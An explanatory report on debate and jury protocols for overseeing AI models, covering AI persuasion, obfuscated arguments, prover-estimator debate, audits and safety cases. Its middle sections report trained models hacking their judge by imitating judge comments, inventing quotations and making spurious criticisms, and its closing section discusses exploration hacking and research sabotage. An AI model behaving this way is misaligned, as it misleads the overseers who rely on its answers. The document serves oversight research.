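AI models can also persuade people by the sheer amount they say. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy issues. The models moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Two coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results. In a separate test, people could donate some of a real £1 bonus. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

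When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage disappeared and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Its messages shrank from 294 words to 55, each came after a delay of about a minute and a half, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

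These were conversations with one persuader and no opponent, mostly about opinions with no correct answer, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. An opposing debater could challenge false claims, but refuting a claim usually takes longer than making it. If A makes 37 claims about the dose program and D has room to answer 12, 25 go unanswered, and a judge may count them in A's favour.

A word limit is the obvious protection. Hackenburg and colleagues changed length and speed together, so their results cannot be used to tell how much a word limit alone would help. When the judge reads a written debate afterwards, the debaters' typing speed does not matter, so only the effect of length would remain.

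#### What the procedure can do about style

Anonymisation removes appeals to reputation. It does nothing about jargon, length or fallacies, because these are in the text itself.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers read GPT-4's answers and then checked them online. Half also received questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research. This guidance gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

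No models debated in that experiment, but the finding points to a risk in any design that relies on the judge to check evidence. A judge who expects the model to be right may look for confirmation and find it. Recchia and colleagues write that a judge should ideally start neutral and not know which side the model under evaluation favours. Hiding the debaters' names serves this purpose only if the vote count also stays hidden until the judge has read the arguments.

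More rounds give an opponent the chance to expose a misleading argument, but also give the debater who made it another turn. If the debaters differ in skill, extra rounds may favour the better writer.

Voting can amplify the effect of style. Suppose each of five independent jurors is right 60% of the time, so their majority is right 68% of the time. If a stylistic technique lowers every juror's accuracy by 8.6 points, to 51.4%, the majority's accuracy falls by about 16 points, to 53%, because all the jurors share the same weakness.

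In the same experiment on detective stories, participants who explained their verdicts by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on matters such as motive. Instructing judges to look for physical evidence might therefore help them, but the result doesn't prove this, since some stories may have had clearer evidence than others.

### Arguments too tangled to check

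A judge who ignores style can still fail if the honest debater cannot find the flaw in the opponent's argument. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020 and called it "obfuscated arguments". *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it using prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves.

Suppose A claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number has a factor, but nobody knows a fast way to find it. A divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. D knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. It has to pick a range, and A then divides that range into ten smaller ones. If only one path leads to the flaw and the debate goes six levels deep, D's guesses will lead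 to it in about one debate in a million.

Debater A can make a flawed argument without knowing where the flaw is. Both debaters know the argument is wrong, but the judge sees one debater with an orderly case and another who cannot say what is wrong with it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this problem arose in earlier experiments without anyone designing it, which suggests that debaters may start using such arguments without being told to.

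A critic can sometimes show that a conclusion is wrong without finding the faulty step. If A divides the dose program into 200 functions and claims that each is correct, D may not know which one is faulty, but it can run the program with an age of zero and show the doubled dose. An organiser should therefore let a critic attack the conclusion directly. This fails when the judge cannot understand or trust any direct test of the conclusion.

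Another solution, used in an earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, is to make the debater write out the whole argument in enough detail for the judge to check any part. This prevents obfuscation, but for a complex program the full argument could be enormous, and debate was meant to avoid that work.

#### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different exchange, in which one model, the prover, defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims. The critic, called the estimator, only estimates how likely each claim is to be true and does not have to find the flaw.

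1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is "yes". A program makes a random draw with that probability, and the prover earns a small reward if the result matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It also lists a few smaller claims that would settle the question.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
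4. The program draws "true" or "false" for each claim using these probabilities, and works out what they imply for the larger question. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The estimator's gain is always the prover's loss.
5. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that claim, with larger rewards each time.
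6. At the last level, the claim is small enough for a person to judge, and the person's verdict replaces the random draw.

Suppose the estimator first gives a claim a probability of 90%, but its probabilities for the smaller claims imply only 60%. A prover that said "too high" gains 0.3 on average, and one that said "too low" loses 0.3, before the protocol scales the reward for the level. The estimator therefore has to be consistent from one level to the next and agree with the person at the end.

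A tangled argument no longer gives the prover an advantage, because the estimator can express its uncertainty as a probability. Suppose exactly one of ten claims is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says "too low", it gains 0.1 in the nine cases where the claim is true and loses 0.9 in the one where it is false, so its average gain is zero.

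#### What the protocol guarantees and assumes

The main theorem compares the rewards of honest and dishonest provers. Let d be the number of levels and ρ (rho) a measure of how sensitive the argument is to small errors. For nearly all questions that meet the assumptions, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least

1 / ρ^(d+1)

whatever the estimator does. Against a suitable estimator, any prover's average reward is at most

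(share of questions it answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η (eta) is an error that the estimator can shrink by using more computing power. A prover that is right on 80% of questions can therefore earn at most about 80% of what an honest one earns, so training should push it towards correct answers. The guarantee is about average rewards over many questions and does not promise a correct verdict in any single debate.

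The first assumption is that the prover can break the question into claims it can answer itself. The second is stability, which means that if each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the larger conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The majority would change only if a quarter of those favourable studies were flawed, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

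Arguments in which every step must be right are much less stable. If a conclusion needs ten claims and fails when any one of them does, ρ is 10. A useful training signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates for an argument with d levels, so the protocol then saves nothing over checking branches at random. With six levels, that is a million debates for ρ = 10 but only 64 for ρ = 2. "The program is safe at every age" has this problem, because being unsafe at one age makes it false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for such claims and debate for those that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

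The protocol tends to reject unstable arguments, even when they are correct. That is the safer mistake for a hospital, but it means a prover may be unable to win with a true answer.

The estimator needs only somewhat more computing power than the prover if the prover uses few claims at each level, but the bound on that power grows roughly eightfold with every additional claim. The proof constructs the estimator by a procedure that requires the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not how to train one. An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem, which the researchers corrected by redefining stability.

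Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, built the first complete version with trained language models and tested it on long texts with checkable answers. They report that incentives were misaligned even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions. The protocol is therefore a promising design for training, but the hospital manager could not use it yet.

Hiding names does not make a tangled argument easier to judge, because the difficulty lies in the reasoning. Extra rounds take the debaters deeper into one branch and leave the others unexamined. Five critics searching separate branches raise the chance of finding the flaw only from one in a million to five in a million. A jury cannot help if no juror can find the flaw, and it may well prefer the orderly case to the critic who seems lost. An organiser can place the burden of proof on the claim that would be dangerous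 if false, and let the judge answer "not shown". If the manager can neither follow nor test A's case for safety, the program should not be installed.

### Training that teaches debaters the judge's weak points

Style and tangled arguments become more dangerous when training rewards them, because a model rewarded for every accepted answer can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that this problem is built into training a model against its own judgements without a reference answer, because the model's verdict on an answer it is shown is not a reliable sign of whether the answer is correct.

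Debate is supposed to limit the problem by rewarding another model for exposing mistakes. The 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues could not test this because it used models that were already trained. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested it by training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems with a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training.

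In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, who wrote a short criticism of the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If it accepted the solution six times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In a third version, a program rewarded the solver by comparing its answer with the known one. This version gave a rough upper limit on what training could achieve.

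| What set the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a criticism | 74.7% |
| Program checks the answer | 77.3% |

The critic added only 2.1 points, about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the baseline and the upper limit. The more important difference came later in training, when the baseline's accuracy fell from its peak while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge remained about as reliable as before. This matters because a developer without known answers cannot see when accuracy peaks and would not know when to stop training.

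The baseline solver learned to write text that looked like a comment from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its answers contained such text when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge examined the solutions less carefully, and its written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When a critic took part, the solver did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

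Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but training soon overrode the instruction, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is a mild test, as they acknowledge, because an instruction in a prompt is easier to unlearn than a goal that a model has acquired in training.

#### When the critic hacks the judge

The critic also has an incentive to win, even when the solution is right. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms until it won on almost every problem, because the judge preferred long texts. The researchers stopped this with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and a penalty for exceeding them. At 150 words, the critic was already more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The researchers conclude that, with current models and protocols, debate training leads to judge hacking unless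 something restricts the players.

Telling the critic to be honest did not work. In one version, its instructions were to confirm correct solutions and criticise only faults that mattered. Early in training it often conceded, but later it rarely did, and it ended up behaving like a critic instructed to attack. It found real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems.

Kenton and colleagues compare their project with a concurrent one by Wells and colleagues, which had similar results. Training with a critic made solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms, and judge hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that project could already solve most of its problems, so Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning to make the task harder. In both projects, solutions improved while criticisms became less honest.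 An organiser who only wants better solutions might accept this, but the hospital manager could not, because he or she has to rely on the criticisms.

A rebuttal from the solver can help when the judge is weak. The researchers weakened their judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff, inventing quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed the critic. When the solver could reply, the judge's verdicts became more reliable, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal brought no advantage.

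The quality of the exchange did not improve in the same way. The solver's rebuttals were emphatic and accusatory, and the critic kept bluffing. The judge apparently did better because the reply drew its attention back to the mathematics.

It is unclear whether the critic needs to learn. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver did no better than the baseline. But they cite Gould and colleagues, who found that adding a critic helped and that optimising it as well added little. If a fixed critic is enough, a developer could avoid much of the critic's judge hacking by not training it.

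#### Whether the truth is easier to argue

Another experiment bears on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The researchers used known answers to train the critic in two ways. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately when rewarded for doing so, and this evidently took much less time than learning to convince the judge of the correct verdict, where it improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too noisy for the critic to learn from.

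The task was harder than an ordinary debate because the critic also had to defend correct solutions. The judge also had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning. An answer may still be right after a critic exposes a faulty step, so the judge has to solve the problem itself to find out. Debate might work better if judges ruled on the disputed step instead. These results all come from mathematics, where an error can be exact and checkable, and the advantage may be smaller on questions of judgement.

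#### What protects a judge from trained debaters

Tricks that a model has learned to put in its text remain after the names are removed. Removing names can even help a debater pose as the organiser or another judge, because a judge who doesn't know who wrote what has less reason to doubt the false identity. The program that removes the names should therefore mark where each contribution starts and ends in a way that the debaters cannot imitate.

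Repeated votes by the same judge offer little protection either. The baseline reward averaged eight votes, and the solver still learned to exploit the errors all eight shared.

The threat is smaller for an organiser who consults finished models without training them on the verdicts. Some of it remains because developers may have trained those models against similar judges. Choosing the most persuasive of many drafts, as Khan and colleagues did, also creates some of the same pressure, though their judges had trustworthy quotations to rely on.

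### Juries with a shared weakness

In 2026, Voudouris, Witte and Akata called for solutions to judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarises their argument that systematic errors in a judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury may reduce the risk. With a jury, a trick has to work on most of the jurors instead of one judge, but this helps only if the jurors do not share the same weakness.

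Juries made of one model share most of their errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* measured error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models. By the formula for effective voters given earlier, five Qwen3 jurors are equivalent to about 1.0 independent juror, and five MiniMax jurors to about 1.3 to 1.4. Predictions of the juries' accuracy that assumed independence were typically off by 8 to 9 points, while those that allowed for the correlation were off by less than one point.

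Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent. All the members had the same instructions, which may be one source of shared error. An organiser could vary the instructions as well as the models, though nobody has shown that this is enough.

The jury experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* fit the theory, because when most members of a jury of identical models held the same false belief, the vote preserved the error. But the debaters defended assigned statements instead of searching for the claims most likely to fool the jury, so the results describe ordinary debates and not the worst case, which Voudouris and colleagues consider crucial. A debater that trains against a jury's majority could learn tricks that work on most of the jurors.

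It is harder to fool all the jurors at once if they do not all rely on the same text. For the dose program, one juror could read the whole exchange, another could read only the objections and the code, and a third could run the program at a range of ages without reading any arguments. Jargon, bluffs and a tangled case for safety could not mislead the third juror, which would see the doubled dose if it tried an age of zero.

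## Testing a protocol before relying on it

A protocol is a complete set of choices about the panel, the labels, the rounds, and the vote or judge that decides the answer. Many of the results so far reversed when researchers changed the models or the questions, so success elsewhere is weak evidence that a hospital's own protocol will work. Anyone who wants to rely on a protocol has to test it on the kind of question it will be used for.

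### Why agreement is no test

Agreement among the panel after a discussion is the easiest thing to check, but it provides very little information. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a small model discussed questions for three rounds. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered their answers the same number of times without seeing one another's.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
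|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy, discussion against a vote on the first answers | +1.2 points | +0.5 points (may be chance) | +1.2 points |
| Change in unanimous wrong answers, discussion against the control | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Two-to-one splits that became unanimous for the original majority's answer, as a share of all that became unanimous | 76% | 73% | 83% |

In a longer run of twelve rounds, 94–99% of panels that initially disagreed became unanimous, compared with about 36% in the control. By the end, three copies were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters. Larger or more varied panels may stay more independent, but an organiser would have to measure that.

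The test therefore needs questions with known answers, including many that most of the panel gets wrong at first. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that models starting in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time, so questions that most of the panel already gets right can't distinguish a good protocol from a bad one. Panels rarely overturned a wrong consensus, but these corrections contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change.

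An organiser can collect questions that the panel gets wrong without being told to, which will include its shared misconceptions. But there may be too few of these, and they don't show what happens when a model is trying to mislead. The organiser should also instruct some members to argue for wrong answers to questions whose correct answers are known. For example, three members could argue that a program with a known fault is safe while two argue that it is unsafe.

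### Whether the truth pays better than a lie

A judge's accuracy can be a misleading measure of a protocol, even on questions with known answers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical protocol called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the model says. In a trial on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time. A judge using OpenTrust would have been right just as often without checking anything the model said.

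Their alternative is the agent score difference, which compares two runs of the same question. The model argues for the right answer in one run and for the wrong answer in the other. The judge gives a probability for the answer the model defended, and the score is

log(probability when the model defends the right answer) − log(probability when it defends the wrong answer)

A positive score means that telling the truth is rewarded more than lying, and a negative score means the reverse. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the score is 0.

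Suppose a judge gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.8 when a model argues for "unsafe", and gives "safe" a probability of 0.6 when the same model argues for "safe". The score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, about 0.29. The table compares this protocol with a hypothetical one whose judge is harder to persuade of anything.

| | First protocol | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in "unsafe" when the model defends it | 0.8 | 0.7 |
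| Belief in "safe" when the model defends it | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Agent score difference | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Average belief in the right answer if the model is truthful 90% of the time | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Average belief in the right answer if the model is truthful half the time | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The first protocol looks better when the model is mostly truthful, but the second performs better once the model is truthful less than 75% of the time. The second protocol also gives the model a much stronger incentive to be truthful.

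Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On a variant of the score that runs from −2 to 2, debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, and consultancy 0.28 to 0.37. Debate did much better than consultancy but only slightly better than the judge alone, raising the judge's average belief in the right answer from about 0.81 to about 0.85.

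For a panel, the organiser can run each question twice, with D defending a different answer each time and everyone else's instructions unchanged. If a vote decides the outcome, the organiser can use the share of runs in which D's answer wins instead of the judge's probability. The result depends on how well D lies on request. If D lies badly, any protocol will look good, and a model that deceives for its own reasons may lie better than D does.

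### What happens as the gap widens

A protocol that works with today's judge and today's panel may fail when the panel improves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this using Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning. If the overseen model's rating at a particular task exceeds the overseer's by g points, the overseer succeeds with probability

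1 / (1 + 10^(g/400))

The researchers had models play four oversight games, including debate, and rated each model separately as the overseer and as the one being overseen. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent has a 1 in 11 chance of winning. The researchers then fitted a curve relating these ratings to the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. The curve is a sloping line that can be flat at either end, because a model may be too weak to play or so strong that further improvement makes no difference.

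In debate, the judge was the overseer. On questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. This result is encouraging, but each of the four question sets had only 20 question-answer pairs, and on one of them judges' ratings hardly improved with capability either.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model's general rating were 400 points higher than the first overseer's. They allowed for a chain of models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, and chose the chain length that gave the best result. The estimate for debate was 51.7%, compared with 9.4% to 13.5% for the other three games. Elasky and colleagues correctly cite debate's rate as the highest of the four, but the comparison favours debate because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, while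 a random player almost never wins the other games.

The estimate is also an extrapolation, since the models in the debate experiment spanned only 274 points. The method behind it is more useful than the forecast itself. An organiser can run the same protocol with three or four judges of different strengths and see how quickly accuracy falls as the judges get weaker. If accuracy falls steeply, the protocol will need another test whenever a stronger model joins the panel.

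### Finding out which part helps

A protocol can beat a single model just by using more computing power. If five models answer a question and then go through two cycles of criticism and revision, that takes 5 + 2 × (5 + 5) = 25 model calls. A comparison is fair only if every alternative gets the same amount of computing power.

| Condition | How it spends the budget | What its gain over the row above measures |
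|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 25 answers from that model, then a vote | – |
| Vote without discussion | Five answers from each of the five models | Variety |
| Private reconsideration | Each model revises its own answers, then a vote | Thinking again |
| Discussion with names | Models read and criticise labelled answers, then vote | Reading what others wrote |
| Discussion without names | The same, with the labels removed | Anonymisation |
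| Judge added | A judge reads the unnamed discussion and decides | Replacing the vote with a judge |

Later calls cost more because they include the whole discussion so far, so the organiser should match the total cost, including the judge's, not just the number of calls. The organiser should choose the best single model using a separate set of questions, because the top scorer on the test itself may have been lucky. This baseline matters because discussion can lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones, as *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) shows.

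Comparing methods that use the same number of model calls can change how a result is interpreted. In *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a model wrote advice to one another before each revision. On competition mathematics, this raised accuracy from 29.8% with ordinary discussion to 35.4%. When the models spent the same number of extra calls criticising their own answers, accuracy reached 33.3%, so nearly two-thirds of the gain did not require advice from others. On graduate-level science questions, advice added 3.9 points and self-criticism only 0.4. Each condition started from newly generated answers, so some of these differences may be due to chance. An organiser can avoid this problem by reusing the same first answers where possible.

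The judge needs baselines too. It should answer first alone, then after reading only the panel's first answers, and finally after reading a discussion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* stresses recording what judges believe beforehand, since otherwise their existing knowledge can be mistaken for an effect of debate. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance that their two conditions for success are met, namely that the critic is better than the judge and that the judge verifies what the critic says. If either condition is missing, the organiser can skip the full test.

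Scoring can also bias the comparison. Batra and colleagues found that models gave answers in an unreadable format most often in the first round. Counting these as wrong would have made the vote on first answers look worse than it was. Macro-F1 is a safer score than accuracy for a judge that tends to approve everything.

### Order, authorship and shared errors

To test for order effects, the organiser runs each question again with the texts in reverse order and counts how many verdicts change. To test the anonymity, the organiser asks each member which text is its own. With five texts, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. If members do much better, the organiser should check whether they favour the texts they recognise.

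Batra and colleagues tested the effect of labels by swapping them between a model's own answer and a peer's, leaving both texts unchanged. They tried placing the text labelled as the model's own both before and after the others. All three models gave more weight to the text labelled as their own, and this effect was 39 to 45 times as large as the effect of moving the text. Choi, Zhu and Li found mostly the opposite, with labels moving models towards their peers' answers. The difference may be because Batra and colleagues made the models answer immediately, without written reasoning. An organiser can't assume which way labels will influence a particular panel.

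To check for shared errors, the organiser compares the number of wrong majorities among the first answers with the number expected if the models made errors independently. Five independent models that are each right 70% of the time would produce a wrong majority on about 33 of 200 questions. A much higher count means that the models tend to fail together, or that the test contains more misleading questions than usual. The organiser should look at the questions with wrong majorities separately.

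The organiser should also record how often discussion corrects wrong answers and how often it makes right answers wrong. In Bao and colleagues' ordinary discussions of competition mathematics, a wrong answer was 0.85 times as likely to become right as a right answer was to become wrong. Accuracy still rose because about three-quarters of the answers were wrong at first, so there were more to correct. With targeted advice, that ratio was 1.96.

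### An audit of 200 questions

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital tests a panel of five models on 200 past software changes that specialists have since found to be safe or unsafe. Each model is right 70% of the time. Most of the panel is right at first on 150 changes and wrong on 50. If the models' errors were independent, most of the panel would be wrong on only about 33.

| Correct verdicts | Most of the panel right at first (150) | Most of the panel wrong at first (50) | All 200 |
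|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the first answers | 150 | 0 | 150 (75%) |
| Judge reads the first answers | 128 | 20 | 148 (74%) |
| Judge reads an anonymous discussion | 144 | 10 | 154 (77%) |

The discussion raises the judge's accuracy by three points, so the hospital would choose it if it looked only at the last column. But the discussion also halves the number of cases in which the judge sides with a correct minority. Most of the panel is wrong about the dose program, so the judge's chance of reaching the right verdict on it would fall from 40% to 20%.

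The evidence for the loss is also stronger than the evidence for the gain. If every changed verdict in the left-hand group changed for the better, and every one in the middle group for the worse, the discussion improved 16 verdicts and worsened 10. If discussion had no real effect, a difference at least that large would arise about one time in three, while ten worsened verdicts and no improved ones among the misleading questions would arise only about one time in 500.

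The better choice also depends on how common misleading questions are. They make up 25% of the test, but if they made up more than about 35% of real cases, the discussion would lower overall accuracy as well. The share could easily be higher than that at a hospital that consults the panel only about its most difficult changes.

Separate figures can also show that a protocol helps more on some questions than its overall result suggests. Bao and colleagues' targeted advice improved on ordinary discussion by 3.6 points overall, but by 7.1 points on questions where at least half of the panel was wrong at first.

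### Average cases and worst cases

Even testing on the 50 difficult questions gives only an average. Suppose that on 90 of 100 questions the judge's belief is 0.9 for a true answer and 0.3 for a false one, and that on the other 10 these values are reversed. The average agent score difference would still look good, at 0.88, but a model that could identify those 10 questions would gain by lying on them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also looking at the worst scores, but leave that for future work.

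If a protocol makes no mistakes on 200 randomly chosen questions, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 15 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. This estimate holds only if future questions resemble those in the test. The organiser can also have people or models search for questions and arguments that fool this particular judge. Finding any is informative, but if they find none, the search may just have been too weak.

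Theory can sometimes provide stronger guarantees. The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantees honesty only on average over many questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol whose guarantee holds for each question separately. One debater breaks a claim into smaller ones and states which are true. The other either wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or picks a smaller claim to examine.

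Suppose a conclusion is true if a majority of 99 studies support it, and the first debater claims that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. An opponent who checks one at random has about a one in four chance of exposing a false claim, and ten independent attempts raise this to about 95%. If the first debater claims only 50 supporting studies, the opponent can object that a single error could reverse the conclusion.

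Each added level of smaller claims reduces the chance of finding the lie in one attempt. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only returns answers. The guarantee also assumes that the person who judges the last small claim is right.

### From checkable questions to the rest

An audit uses questions with known answers, but a supervisor most needs help with questions that nobody can easily check. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairs, the judge could test a criticism by working through an example. If the criticism is that a research plan rests on a doubtful assumption, the judge may have no example to work through. Elasky and colleagues say it is a hypothesis, which their experiments do not test, that their results transfer to such tasks. Kenton and colleagues warn that results on tasks involving value judgments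 or ambiguous correctness may differ from those on their mathematics problems.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives two more specific reasons for doubt. Some true answers, such as a researcher's sense of which project will work, may come from experience with many cases and have no step-by-step argument behind them. Some false answers may also have a persuasive argument that uses a word in two senses. For example, "safe" could mean "passes the hospital's tests" in one step and "cannot harm a patient" in the next, and a judge who sees only one step would miss the change.

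An organiser can estimate part of the loss by using checkable questions but not letting the judge run the program or look anything up. If the protocol's advantage then disappears, it probably came from the checking. Questions that specialists can settle only after weeks of work are closer to those that really can't be checked, but they are expensive to use. Neither test can reveal a human bias that the specialists share with the judge.

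### What a safety case would require

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. Their case covers a system that developers would train through judged debate, rather than a panel of already trained models. The case rests on four claims.

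| Claim | Evidence it needs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to play the debate game well | A guarantee that the system isn't holding back better strategies | Nobody knows how to obtain this guarantee reliably |
| Playing well means giving correct answers, with few exceptions | A proof about the protocol, and judges without large systematic errors | Unstable arguments and unknown human biases |
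| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training on debates about the system's real work | Harm may come before the training corrects it |
| The remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster | A setting where serious harm takes many wrong actions | The setting may not be like that |

An audit like the hospital's bears mainly on the second claim. The first is difficult to establish because a system could engage in exploration hacking, deliberately avoiding a strong counterargument during training so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues suggest, among other ideas, continuing to train one debater while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, its opponent was probably not holding back a much better strategy. But judge hacking is also most likely during training, and a reward that the system can exploit would undermine the case.

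For the fourth claim, they imagine the system working in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, after which it sends out a research paper and the developers reset the data centre. The developers check the paper through repeated debates and use it only if it passes every time. Sabotage would then require a certain number of undetected wrong actions, and the low error rate is supposed to make that many unlikely. The dose program differs because one wrong "safe" could kill a patient. Buhl and colleagues say their argument does not hold in such high-stakes settings and, with current techniques, is not strong even in the setting they chose.

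*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this line of research because alignment safety cases tend to justify a finished system at deployment. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, the paper says, a safety case should address hazards throughout a system's life. A hospital that followed the industry practice would first identify how a wrong dose could reach a patient, and would repeat the audit whenever a supplier replaced one of the models.
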